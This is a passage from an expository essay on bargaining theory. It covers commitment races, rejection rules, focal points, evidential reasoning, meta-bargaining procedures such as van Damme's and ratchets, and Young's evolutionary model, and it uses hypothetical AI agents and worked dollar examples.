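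The two of them are then in a commitment race, in which each gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences are prone to such races because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. If two such agents play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

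Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other by the time they commit, not on clock time. If Alice binds herself at nine and Bob binds himself at noon without having heard about it, her commitment doesn't influence his. Working out what the other will probably do also counts as learning about them, so both are under pressure to commit before they have thought for long.

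Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up at war. Even a small difference between the standards can be enough to cause conflict. If Alice and Bob, in the earlier $100 example, each insist on whichever solution suits them better, their demands add up to $104.87 and they lose the whole $100.

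Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might make such a crude commitment, because they make it early, when they still know little. Both would be better off if they both thought for longer, but each does better by committing sooner.

### Why Bob might prefer not to look

Bob could avoid a clash by finding out what Alice will demand before he chooses his own program. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why Bob might prefer not to, even if both of them can make fully credible conditional commitments and neither has any private information.

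Suppose Alice has registered her program on a trusted server where Bob can read it, and the program can detect whether he has read it before submitting his own. Alice reasons that if Bob looked, he probably wanted to fit his demand to hers, which makes him more likely to concede. She therefore adds a clause that demands more if he looked, say $8 of the $10 instead of $5. Bob anticipates the clause. If he looks, he gets $2 and there is no conflict. If he insists on $5 without looking, he gets $5 if her program demands no more than $5, and nothing otherwise. To maximize his expected money, he should insist on $5 without looking if he thinks the chance that their demands are compatible is above 40%.

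Alice could watch the server herself and commit to a high demand as soon as Bob reads its contents, so she doesn't need a program that can detect whether he looked.

Bob might instead submit, without looking at Alice's program, one that demands $5 but comes down to $2 if this clashes with her program's demand. Alice's program can read his, so she adds a different clause to hers, which demands $8 if the other program comes down after a clash. Bob's flexibility costs him $3. If he expects this clause and is willing to take the risk, he will submit a program that insists on $5 whatever it reads. But Alice may have submitted one that insists on $6, for similar reasons. They then get nothing, even though each program could read the other perfectly.

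The rejection rule also accepts larger demands sometimes, but never often enough for Alice to profit from demanding more. This makes not looking safer for Bob, because he now gets about $1.25 on average, instead of nothing, when he clashes with a demand of $8. Not looking is worthwhile if the chance of a compatible demand is above 20%.

But the rule can't influence Alice if she committed to demanding $8 without reading it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes this point against people who think that committing to a fair policy solves bargaining. Bob doesn't let his policy depend on Alice's, because he doesn't want her to exploit him, so he has no good reason to be confident that she will let hers depend on his.

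People learn to avoid seeing a rival's demand before making their own, at least in a simple game. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, had pairs of players divide 100 points. Players A and B each named a demand, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. B first decided whether to see A's demand before responding. In one version, A knew what B had decided. A players then demanded 63 points on average from a B who was going to look and 50 from one who wasn't. B players earned 31 points on average when they looked and 46 when they didn't. Fewer than 40% of them chose not to look in the first of the fifteen rounds, but more than 85% did towards the end.

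In another version, A couldn't tell whether B would look and demanded about 60 points either way. B players who didn't look earned 21 points, compared with 34 for those who did. Refusing to look therefore helped B only if A could see the refusal.

Blindness was fairly safe in the version where A knew about it, because nearly 90% of the players on each side demanded exactly 50. Agents without such an obvious split would clash more often. Game theorists usually predict that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, but this game has many, so Alice and Bob would need accurate beliefs about which one the other expects. DiGiovanni objects that they may have a reason to avoid learning this, since a party that learns enough to match the other's demand may end up in an equilibrium that is worse for it.

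None of this makes clashes inevitable, and DiGiovanni doesn't think it does. It also doesn't follow that Bob should avoid all information about Alice. Learning about her hurts him only if she would demand more as a result. If she offers to limit the damage from a clash, for example, he should ignore the offer only if he has a specific reason to think that hearing it would hurt him, beyond the general idea that it is bad to "move second".

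### Ignoring where a demand came from

Yudkowsky believes that commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. He would apply the rejection rule to any greedy demand, no matter when the other side committed to it, so committing earlier wouldn't help them. Mikhail Samin, another defender of the rule, adds that an agent can decide which information to use, so it needn't matter when the agent learns of a demand. Both would respond the same way to a demand for $9 whether it came from a person, a program or a stone with the demand painted on it. If they made an exception for things that can't change their demands, people would turn themselves into such things.

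The policy loses money when the other party really can't respond to it. Suppose a machine demands $9 of the $10 because of a programming error, and its owner has died. Giving in would earn the agent $1. If the agent gives in only 55% of the time, it earns 55 cents on average, and an average of $4.50 of the $10 is lost. The loss achieves nothing if nobody who might build another machine ever hears about it. The machine is then just an obstacle, like the boulder rolling down the hill, but its code may look the same as that of a machine built to extract money.

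This cost is fairly small compared with what the policy can save. Suppose everybody would build a $9 machine against someone who always gives in. An agent who follows the rule instead does better if more than about one person in ten responds by agreeing to an equal split. In the earlier game of Chicken, the figure was about half, because refusing to give in risks a crash.

Compared with an equal split, building a machine that demands $9 loses its owner five cents on average against an agent who follows the rule, and gains $4 against one who gives in. If the owner can't tell the two apart beforehand, building the machine is worthwhile when more than about one agent in eighty gives in. Agents who follow the rule can raise this threshold by accepting the $9 demand less often, but they then lose more money whenever they meet a machine.

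Defenders of the rule expect a greedy agent to ask for less because its victims have committed to refusing high demands. But the greedy agent may equally expect its victims to give in because it has committed to a high demand, and it may ignore their policies just as firmly as they ignore its commitment. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* nevertheless predicts that greedy demands will be less common than fair ones, because fair demands are compatible with those of more agents. An agent with unusual goals or beliefs might still think a greedy demand worth the risk.

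Updateless agents, which keep to a good policy whatever they learn, seem to have no reason to hurry. Such an agent can read Alice's demand at any time and still act as though it hadn't. It can also think for longer, which protects it from committing out of ignorance, for instance before it has considered some other fair solution.

But if two updateless agents each ignore the other's demands, they are back to playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. In the earlier version of that game, where each driver loses 100 in a crash, going straight has the higher expected payoff if a driver is more than about 95% sure that the other will swerve. If each lost only 10, being 64% sure would be enough. Two drivers with different initial beliefs can both be that confident, and they will then crash because neither lets later evidence about the other change its decision.

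Being updateless may also be hard. The agent has to work out what would have looked best before it learned what it now knows. It then has to convince others that it will act on the answer, even though using new information is better in almost every other decision.

### Refusing to join a conciliatory procedure

One side may refuse a procedure that makes clashes less destructive, even though it seems like something both should accept. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives an example with two AI systems, Friendly, which has the goals its designers intended, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight, and doesn't mind fighting very much. Clippy therefore opts out of a procedure that would replace fighting with a smaller loss, because Friendly would then have less to fear from a clash and might demand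 more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Clippy and Friendly have $10 to divide and Clippy claims $8. Clippy thinks that without a procedure, there is a 90% chance Friendly will settle for $2 and a 10% chance it will insist on $5, in which case they will fight and get nothing. Clippy therefore expects $7.20 on average. Now someone suggests Armstrong's rule, under which each party gets what the other considers fair for it. If Friendly would respond by claiming $5 for certain, Clippy would get only $5, so it refuses to join.

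If joining didn't affect Friendly's claim, Clippy would expect

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7,

and would agree. Friendly would also gain a little, because it would get $2 for certain instead of $1.80 on average. Friendly could therefore promise to claim no more if Clippy joins than if Clippy stays out.

To trust this promise, Clippy has to check what Friendly would have claimed in a negotiation that won't take place. If Friendly is a short program with fixed inputs, Clippy can run it twice, telling it once that Clippy has joined and once that Clippy hasn't. The check is much harder if Friendly keeps learning and reasoning before it makes its claim, because Clippy then has to work out what Friendly would have learned and concluded in the other case. Friendly might also take Clippy's agreement to the procedure as evidence that Clippy fears a fight more than it had let on, and raise its claim for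 that reason.

Friendly could also keep its promise and still cheat. If it is sure that Clippy will join, it can plan to claim $5 whether or not Clippy joins, because it will never have to risk a fight over the claim it would have made if Clippy had stayed out. Clippy therefore needs to know what Friendly would have claimed if it hadn't expected a procedure. Friendly can prove this most easily with a claim it recorded before anyone suggested the procedure. But it might not have recorded one, and telling agents to record their claims early, before they know much about each other, encourages the haste that causes commitment races.

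### When both sides try to commit

Economists have modelled contests between commitments since the early 1980s. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Rohan Dutta, 2011) presents a version of Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, in which two parties announce their demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each party can stick to its demand or back down at a cost that only it knows, which is either zero or more than the whole surplus. Each party hopes to be the only one with the high cost.

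If each party has probability q of facing the high cost, there is always an equilibrium in which they lose the whole surplus with probability q², which is 81% when q is 90%. When q is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of losing the whole surplus.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) assume that the parties can bind themselves irrevocably at a low cost. In some equilibria, one party gets the whole surplus. In the only equilibrium that treats the parties alike, they probably fail to agree. In the 2008 version, attempts to commit may fail, and both parties try to commit to demanding the whole surplus.

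For example, suppose each attempt to commit succeeds half the time, and Alice and Bob split the $10 equally if neither is committed. If Bob tries to commit to demanding everything, Alice loses nothing by doing the same. When his attempt succeeds, she gets nothing either way, and when only hers succeeds, she gets $10 instead of $5. So both try, both succeed and get nothing a quarter of the time, and each expects $3.75 instead of the $5 they would get if neither tried.

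In that example, greedy demands are as easy to commit to as modest ones. Dutta shows that the result can change when they aren't. In his main variation, backing down can cost any amount from zero upwards, and both sides learn the cost almost exactly after making their demands. Suppose Alice demands $6, Bob demands $8, and backing down would cost either of them $3. Bob would rather back down than have no deal, because the $4 Alice leaves him is more than the cost. Alice wouldn't, because Bob leaves her only $2, so she can hold out and get her $6. When both parties face the same cost, each wants to make the more modest demand, and no equilibrium involves disagreement. Disagreement also disappears when the costs are independent, if high costs are likely enough.

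Dutta's example is a dispute between the Indian activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. At first, neither side knew how the public would react. Hazare's campaign then attracted so much support that he would have lost a great deal of credibility by backing down. Everyone could see this, and the government, which had less to lose, gave way.

In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta again lets the parties' demands determine how firmly they can commit. Parties who are familiar with each other agree at once. As the penalty for conceding becomes very large, the model selects a bargaining solution proposed by Ehud Kalai, which keeps the parties' gains in a fixed proportion.

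How long a commitment lasts also matters. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, study parties who take turns making offers and whose commitments lapse after each round. The parties agree immediately, but the responder has the advantage. The proposer gains nothing from committing, because it can make whatever offer it likes. Knowing this, the responder commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather give than wait. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, study durable commitments that lapse at random. They find that both sides start with incompatible demands and hold out until one commitment lapses. The terms they reach are more equal when commitments lapse sooner.

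Human subjects are much less aggressive than these models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs play an ultimatum game over €12, in which the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing if they failed to agree. In theory, a responder who can bind herself first should demand €10. Responders with this option demanded about half the money or slightly more. When both players could bind themselves at the same time, both usually committed to half. By the later rounds, pairs in both versions lost almost no money by failing to agree, while pairs in the ordinary ultimatum game still lost some.

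Allowing commitments therefore helped people who already shared a standard. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results, but two programs written by strangers may have neither motive.

### Checking whether a commitment will work

Before relying on a rejection rule, its designer should check that the proposer can see it. Being able to download the code may not be enough, because the proposer also has to work out from it that $5 is the best offer. A proposer who notices only that the program accepts $1 more than half the time may offer $1.

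The commitment must also be binding, so the designer should check that the program will still refuse after a low offer arrives and that its owner can't then replace it or reopen the talks. Public promises bind people only as much as breaking them would hurt them. Miettinen and Perea quote Schelling's example of union officials who want $2 but expect an employer to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the employer can afford $2 and that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. The negotiators then can't accept $1.60 without risking their jobs.

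Whether the commitment is early enough depends on what the other side knew when it bound itself. A policy published on Monday won't deter someone who locks in a demand on Tuesday without reading it. Sending the policy directly to likely opponents may help, though they have a reason not to open the message if the sender can tell whether they opened it.

Finally, the fair share the rule protects must not depend on what the other side claims. The designer can test this by running the program against increasingly greedy opponents and checking that none of them gets a higher expected payoff than an opponent who makes a fair offer. The designer can then vary what the program is told about the opponent, such as whether the opponent read the program first or agreed to a conciliatory procedure, to see whether the program demands more from those who accommodate it.

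A program that insists on $9 can pass all of these tests as easily as one that protects a share of $5.

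## Reaching a shared standard by reasoning and by negotiation

Suppose Alice's program protects a share of $6 out of $10, and so does Bob's. Both commitments are firm, and the two programs will lose money every time they meet. Alice and Bob need a common standard before they commit. If they have never dealt with each other, each could try to work out what the other is likely to think is fair, or they could negotiate the standard.

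### Focal points and symmetry

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked people where and when they would go if they had to meet someone in New York but hadn't agreed on a place or a time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such options focal points. In another puzzle, two people each split $100 into two piles and win only if their piles match. Most people made two piles of $50.

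In those puzzles, neither person minds which option they settle on. When Alice and Bob divide $10, each wants more than $5, so symmetry has to resolve a conflict of interest as well as help them coordinate. If Alice considers claiming $6 because she wants more money, Bob has the same reason to claim $6, and together they would claim $12. $5 is the most that either can claim for a reason that applies equally to both.

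This argument is much weaker when the problem looks different from the two sides. In the earlier $100 example, Alice's utility is her number of dollars and Bob's is the square root of his. A person who hears about the $100 will think of $50 first, but a program that receives only a list of possible pairs of utilities can't identify the pair that comes from equal money. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also treat the parties alike, but they give Alice $66.67 and $61.80 respectively. These two solutions always agree when the utilities are symmetric, so an appeal to symmetry settles only the cases where their supporters already agree.

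Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, looks for a focal point among agents who are too far apart to communicate, but who could all gain if each gave some weight to the others' goals. Treutlein suggests Nash's solution, because it rests on plausible axioms. Rescaling everybody's utilities in some standard way and maximising the sum would be simpler, but it can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had compromised. Nash's solution needs a disagreement point, though, and it isn't obvious what disagreement means for agents who never talk. Treutlein leaves open whether it means that each agent does what benefits itself or that each does what would strengthen its bargaining position.

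### Expecting the other side to reason alike

If Alice and Bob run the same program on the same information, he will demand whatever she demands. If she demands $8 of the $10, so does he, and both get nothing. She should therefore demand $5. Under evidential or logical decision theory, she can reason as though her choice determined his. A causal decision theorist would object that her demand has no effect on his.

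The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability m that Bob will make the same demand as she does, whatever it is. If he doesn't reason as she does, she thinks there is a 90% chance that he will settle for $2 and a 10% chance that he will insist on $5. Demanding $5 then gets her $5 in every case, while demanding $8 gets her, on average,

(1 − m) × 0.9 × 8.

So $5 is the better demand if m is more than about 31%. Even if she thought a dissimilar Bob would accept almost nothing, a 50% chance of similarity would be enough. But the calculation assumes that Bob never asks for more than $5 unless she does, which makes $5 a safe demand.

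Similarity also doesn't tell the agents which split to expect. Treutlein defines a dependency equilibrium as a set of beliefs about how the agents' actions are correlated, where each agent's action is the best one for it given those beliefs. In the $10 game, suppose both believe that if Bob asks for more than $1, Alice will have demanded all $10, and that if Alice asks for anything but $9, Bob will have demanded all $10. Then Alice does best by asking for $9, and Bob by asking for $1. Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. If both demand all $10, they get nothing, but this is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by asking for less. Every split that gives both of them something is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

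Even agents who want to help each other need a common standard. Treutlein shows that they can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Alice can spend an hour producing 3 units of utility for herself or 2 for Bob, and Bob can produce 3 for himself or 2 for her. If each counts the other's utility double, they work for each other and both get 2, whereas both would get 3 if they counted all utility equally.

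Such agents can gain less from cooperating when they doubt that they are similar. Treutlein models two types of agent with different goals, each of which can spend resources on either type's goals. If utility rises with the square root of the resources, the gains from cooperating fall roughly with the square of the probability that each type assigns to the other. Halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gains, because each type gives less and also expects less in return.

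### Sharing a decision theory without sharing a procedure

The argument from similarity works only if Alice and Bob share a whole decision procedure. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also by DiGiovanni, points out that sharing a decision theory isn't enough. Two evidential decision theorists can differ in how they model the problem, which evidence they notice and how they approximate calculations that are too hard to do exactly. Even if both follow the same theory, Alice may see the $100 as a set of possible utilities and claim $66.67, while Bob sees it as a sum of money and claims $50. DiGiovanni later added that even agents who share all of this may have different evidence when they choose their programs.

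Capable agents may not converge on the same bargaining method, because how well a method works depends on who is on the other side. They do converge on the best methods for many other problems, such as multiplication, where any two competent calculators get the same product from the same numbers.

Suppose Alice expects nine out of ten counterparts to insist on $5 and the tenth to settle for $2. Demanding $5 gets her $5 every time, and demanding $8 gets her 80 cents on average. Bob expects seven in ten to settle for $2 and the rest to insist on $5, so demanding $8 gets him $5.60 on average. Each has chosen the better of these two demands for the agents they expect to meet. When they meet each other, Alice demands $5 and Bob demands $8, for a total of $13. They might have learned their expectations from different populations or simply started with different expectations.

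DiGiovanni adds that agents may have to make important bargaining decisions before they are capable enough for their methods to have converged, and that an agent that can make its choice less dependent on the other's has a reason to do so if it is confident that the other will give in. Bob may therefore try to get rid of the similarity that restrains Alice.

DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic that rational agents fall into several clusters, and that an agent can accurately predict only members of its own cluster by examining its own reasoning. Agents from different clusters would have much the same trouble as the programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

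### What a rational opponent will do

In an older argument, which doesn't depend on any link between the two decisions, Alice puts herself in Bob's position, works out what a rational person would do there, and chooses her best reply. DiGiovanni quotes David Pearce's 1984 objection that this assumes Bob has only one rational choice. If he has several, Alice may prepare for the wrong one. Cristina Bicchieri, whom DiGiovanni also quotes, argues that Alice and Bob may be unable to predict each other's choices even when each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Even if they also know each other's beliefs in this way, they may still predict wrongly if those beliefs were inconsistent to begin with.

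Reasoning can lead to a definite answer if we assume enough about the parties' beliefs. *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization* (Nakayama, 1988) treats bargaining as a one-shot decision by two parties who each assign probabilities to what the other will do. It derives Nash's solution from three axioms about how the parties form those beliefs.

A simple belief shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob's chance of accepting a demand is proportional to the utility it leaves him. If she demands x of the $100, he accepts with probability √(100 − x)/10, and she expects

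x√(100 − x)/10.

This is a tenth of the product that Nash's solution maximises, so she demands $66.67. If Bob believes the same about her, he demands $33.33, and the two demands add up to exactly $100. But if he thinks she will accept anything that leaves her $40, he demands $60. He is just as rational, and only his belief about her has changed.

### The advantage of an even split

In the comments on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*, a reader wrote that Alice can have good reasons to make a moderate demand without any link between her decision and Bob's. She might run his code and see that it refuses high demands, or she might think that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities are important. The original essay attributes the wider acceptance of fair demands to a kind of symmetry.

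Anyone who would accept a demand of $8 would also accept a demand of $5, so the lower demand is bound to be more widely acceptable. But by that reasoning $4 is better still. What favours $5 is that many agents who have never met are likely to insist on exactly that amount. Suppose that out of 100 possible counterparts, 80 insist on $5, 10 insist on $6 and 10 settle for $2. Alice can then expect the following:

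| Alice's demand | Counterparts with a compatible demand | Alice expects |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 100 | $4.00 |
| $5.00 | 90 | $4.50 |
| $5.01 | 10 | $0.50 |
| $8.00 | 10 | $0.80 |

If Alice asks for one cent more than $5, she loses 80 of the 90 deals. Acceptance doesn't drop this sharply just above an unusual standard, so two agents who know little about each other have a good reason to choose the usual one. That reason is only as strong as their belief that others will choose it too. If Alice thought that 90% of counterparts would accept a demand of $5 and more than 56% would accept $8, she would demand $8.

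The table also shows that if she insists on $5, she gets nothing from the ten who want $6. DiGiovanni warns that strictly insisting on a fair share is risky with anyone who has already committed to demanding more. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects only to treating this as assured. DiGiovanni is also unenthusiastic about looking for ever more attractive symmetric solutions, because the harder problem is an agent that expects to gain by refusing all of them.

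Reasoning makes an even split likely when two strangers with no other relevant differences divide $10. It leaves at least three candidate ways to divide the $100, so Alice and Bob will have to negotiate.

### Van Damme's procedure

Alice and Bob can bargain over which bargaining solution to apply. Economists call this meta-bargaining. Van Damme (1986) proposed a procedure for it in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*. Each party names a solution, and they apply both to the feasible payoffs. If the answers conflict, they delete every outcome that gives either party more than that party's own solution just gave it. They then apply the same two solutions to the remaining outcomes, and repeat.

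In the $100 example, Alice prefers Nash's solution, which gives her $66.67, and Bob prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky, which gives her $61.80 and him $38.20. After the first round, she can't get more than $66.67 and he can't get more than $38.20. Nash's solution still gives Alice $66.67, because the first round removed only other outcomes. Kalai–Smorodinsky depends on the most that each party could get. In utility, Alice's maximum has fallen by a third, from 100 to 66.67, and Bob's has fallen by 38%, from 10 to 6.18 (the square root of 38.20). Because Bob's maximum has fallen by more, the solution now gives Alice $64.38.

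| Round | Nash gives Alice | Kalai–Smorodinsky gives Alice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $66.67 | $61.80 |
| 2 | $66.67 | $64.38 |
| 3 | $66.67 | $65.56 |
| 4 | $66.67 | $66.12 |
| 5 | $66.67 | $66.39 |

The gap roughly halves in each round, and in the limit Alice gets $66.67. So Bob gains nothing by naming Kalai–Smorodinsky when Alice names Nash, and both naming Nash is an equilibrium here. Both naming Kalai–Smorodinsky is not an equilibrium, because Alice would get $61.80 and could raise this to $66.67 by switching to Nash. Van Damme proved that Nash's solution is the only one that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. Other solutions can be equilibria in particular problems, such as symmetric ones, where all the permitted solutions agree.

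Under the rejection rule, every pair of claims that adds up to the total is stable. Van Damme's procedure leaves only the Nash outcome in this example, even if Bob still believes Kalai–Smorodinsky is the fair standard and names it. Overstating his standard doesn't help him either, as long as he has to choose from the permitted solutions.

Those permitted solutions must satisfy four axioms, according to a review of *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*: Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence from the scale of utilities, and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity means that a party never loses when the other becomes more risk-averse. In the $100 example, if Bob's utility rose in proportion to his money, symmetry would give each of them $50. Bob is actually more risk-averse than that, so risk sensitivity requires every permitted solution to give Alice at least $50. The permitted formulas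 also take only utilities as input, so Bob cannot name an equal split of the money. This excludes one side of the original dispute between $50 and $66.67.

The procedure also takes the utilities as given, so Bob could still do better by sending an agent with different preferences.

### Variants and rival procedures

Van Damme's procedure can waste money. If Alice names Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bob names Nash, each has named the standard that favours the other. She can then get at most $61.80 and he can get at most $33.33, which leaves nearly $5 that neither can have. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that the mechanism isn't Pareto-optimal and proposes a modified version that leads to the same conclusion as the original. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel 2002) drops the entry rules and lets any number of parties name any bargaining solution, and the outcome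 is still Nash's solution.

Ordinary haggling can lead to the same place. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes a result of Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky about two parties who take turns to make offers. Suppose each round of delay multiplies both parties' utilities by δ, a number slightly below 1. Let a be Alice's share in dollars when she makes the offer, and b be Bob's share when he does. Each proposer offers just enough that the other doesn't prefer to wait. For Alice, waiting is like losing a fraction of her dollars, so Bob offers her δa. Since Bob's utility is a square root, she can get away with offering him δ²b. This gives

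a = 100 − δ²b and b = 100 − δa, so a = 100(1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³).

If each delay reduces their utility by 10%, Alice gets $70.11 when she makes the first offer. If the reduction is 1%, she gets $67.00, and as it approaches zero, her share approaches the Nash solution's $66.67. She gets the larger share because Bob will accept a larger cut in dollars to avoid the same percentage loss of utility.

The parties have reason to argue about procedures because some reasonable ones lead to solutions other than Nash's. Kıbrıs mentions one by Hervé Moulin that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) analyses a procedure in which the players can revise their claims to reach a compromise or pursue them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. This procedure leads to the Nash solution if the rules allow no revisions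 and to Kalai–Smorodinsky if they allow all of them. Alice would therefore give up nearly $5 of the $100 to have revisions banned.

The differences can be much larger. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a mechanism of Chun's so that only the egalitarian solution is always an equilibrium. That solution would give Alice $9.51 with the utilities as they stand.

### Raising the disagreement point

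Other procedures build on what the parties already agree about. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, describe one for two players who propose different solutions. Each stage improves the disagreement point, which converges to the Pareto frontier.

As an example of such a ratchet, suppose Alice again names Nash and Bob names Kalai–Smorodinsky. Both solutions give her at least $61.80 and him at least $33.33. Alice and Bob make a binding agreement to keep those amounts even if talks break down, then apply their solutions again from this new disagreement point. Both solutions now give Alice about $64.26, differing by less than a tenth of a cent. They agree so closely because only about $5 is left to divide. Over that range Bob's utility curve is nearly straight, and when both curves are straight, both solutions divide the remaining money equally.

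The ratchet also works on wider disagreements. If Bob insists on equal money and Alice on Nash's solution, the first round secures $50 for her and $33.33 for him. In the second round, Bob's standard gives Alice $58.33 and her own gives her $58.55, so the amount in dispute falls from $16.67 to 22 cents.

Diffractor suggested a ratchet like this for problems with several ROSE points. On the earlier kinked frontier, from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0), every ROSE point gives each party at least about 0.5. The parties can therefore guarantee each other 0.5 and then look for the ROSE points of the smaller problem that remains. These give Alice about 0.67, 0.75 and 0.78. Repeating the step raises the guaranteed amount from 0.5 to 0.67 and then to 0.72, and the candidates get closer to the corner, where each party gets 0.75. Bargaining over the remaining points rules some of them out on this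 frontier, but Diffractor hasn't proved that it always will, and one reader doubted that it would rule out any. Diffractor also isn't sure how to extend the idea to more than two parties.

Another reader asked what would stop a stubborn player from threatening to wreck everything unless the others accept that player's favourite point. Diffractor answered that a breakdown in the third round destroys only what the parties have not yet secured. In the $100 example, Bob could destroy at most about $5 by refusing to cooperate in the second round. But he can also put the whole $100 at stake by refusing at the start, when nothing is secure, and demanding that Alice accept his standard before he guarantees her anything. Diffractor concedes that such people will always exist, and that the best one can do is make sure they don't gain by it. To do that, Alice again needs something like the rejection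 rule.

A ratchet without a penalty also rewards skewed claims. Suppose Alice and Bob both think that $5 each is a fair division of $10, but Alice claims $6. They secure $5 for her and $4 for him, then divide the last dollar equally, so her false claim earns her an extra 50 cents. In Diffractor's version, a party can argue only for one of the ROSE points, so on the kinked frontier Alice can't claim more than 0.83. In a general ratchet, she can claim any amount up to the total.

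### Choosing the procedure

When Alice named Nash and Bob named Kalai–Smorodinsky, Alice got $66.67 under van Damme's procedure and $64.26 under the ratchet. Only the procedure differed, so Alice will prefer van Damme's and Bob will prefer the ratchet. If they also bargain over which procedure to use, they need another procedure to settle that.

Economists have studied related questions since 1953, when Nash proposed what is now called the Nash program. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, describes it as an agenda to connect solutions based on axioms with games that people could play. Such a game can explain how parties who follow its rules would reach Nash's solution, but it doesn't give Bob a reason to accept the rules.

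The dispute over procedures may involve less money than the dispute over solutions. The choice between van Damme's procedure and the ratchet is worth $2.41 to Alice, about half as much as the choice between the two solutions. But the stakes need not shrink at each level. Once procedures are negotiable, Bob can propose the one that leads to the egalitarian solution, and the gap between $66.67 and $9.51 is far wider than the original gap. Meta-bargaining therefore ends the dispute only for parties who already accept a procedure.

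An outsider could choose the shared standard for the two agents. *Compromise by “multimatum”* (2026) considers two Roman consuls, Caesar and Bibulus, who must agree on a policy. It puts their preferences on a common scale and defines a compromise as the policy that makes the worse-off consul as well off as possible. To reach it, one consul makes a proposal, and a single round of counterproposals follows. The arbitrator or constitution-maker who sets up this procedure doesn't need to know what the consuls want. But whoever chooses the procedure also chooses the standard of fairness, and two agents without a common authority have nobody to make that choice for them.

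Alice and Bob might also agree on a procedure more easily before they know what they will be bargaining about. Someone who expects to be the more risk-averse party about half the time has little reason to prefer the procedure that favours Alice here. But a company that makes thousands of small deals knows it will usually be in Alice's position, and can hold out for van Damme's procedure years before it meets Bob.

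## Reaching a shared standard through experience

Alice and Bob might also come to share a standard by dealing with each other many times, without choosing a procedure. In *Planecrash*, the children who use the rejection rule refuse fewer offers over time, perhaps because they learn what the others consider fair. But an agent that learns its standard from others' claims gives them a reason to skew those claims.

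Suppose Alice and Bob divide $10 every week. Both think $5 each is fair, and both apply a 10% penalty. After each deal, Bob also moves his view of Alice's fair share a tenth of the way towards whatever she claimed. If she claims $6 once, she gets $4.89 that week, 11 cents less than by being honest. But Bob now thinks $5.10 is fair for her. If she claims $5.10 from then on, he agrees, and after two more deals she has more than made up her loss. If he moved only a hundredth of the way, she would need twelve deals instead of two. So learning slowly doesn't protect him from someone he will meet every week for years.

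Sincere people face a similar temptation. Suppose Alice thinks she deserves $6 and Bob thinks she deserves $4. If each moves a tenth of the way towards the other's view after every deal, their views will converge on $5. If Alice moves half as fast as Bob, they will converge on $5.33, and if she never moves, on $6. Each does better by learning more slowly than the other, and if both slow down for this reason, they may hardly learn at all.

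If Bob instead learned only from deals between other people, Alice would gain nothing by skewing the claims she makes to him. The best-known model of how a bargaining standard emerges works roughly this way.

### Bargaining by precedent

In *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993), the economist Peyton Young imagines two classes of people, such as landlords and tenants. In each period, a member of one class plays Nash's demand game with a member of the other, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than there is to divide. Each player first looks at a random sample of recent deals and picks the demand that would have done best against the other class's demands in that sample. Occasionally someone demands an arbitrary amount by mistake.

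If nobody made mistakes, the two classes would settle on some division and stay there, and almost any division could become the convention. But a run of mistakes can move them from one convention to another. In the long run, when mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time at the convention that takes the most mistakes to dislodge.

In the $100 example, suppose everyone in one class has Alice's utility and everyone in the other has Bob's square-root utility. They make demands in whole dollars, each samples 1,000 past demands, and the convention is $50 each. If someone in Bob's class sees a few demands for $51 in his sample, he can keep asking for $50 and risk a clash, or settle for $49. He would lose about 1% of his utility by giving up the dollar, so he settles once about 10 of the 1,000 demands are for $51. Someone in Alice's class would lose 2%, so she settles only once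 there are about 20 such demands. Mistakes are therefore more likely to shift the convention in favour of Alice's class.

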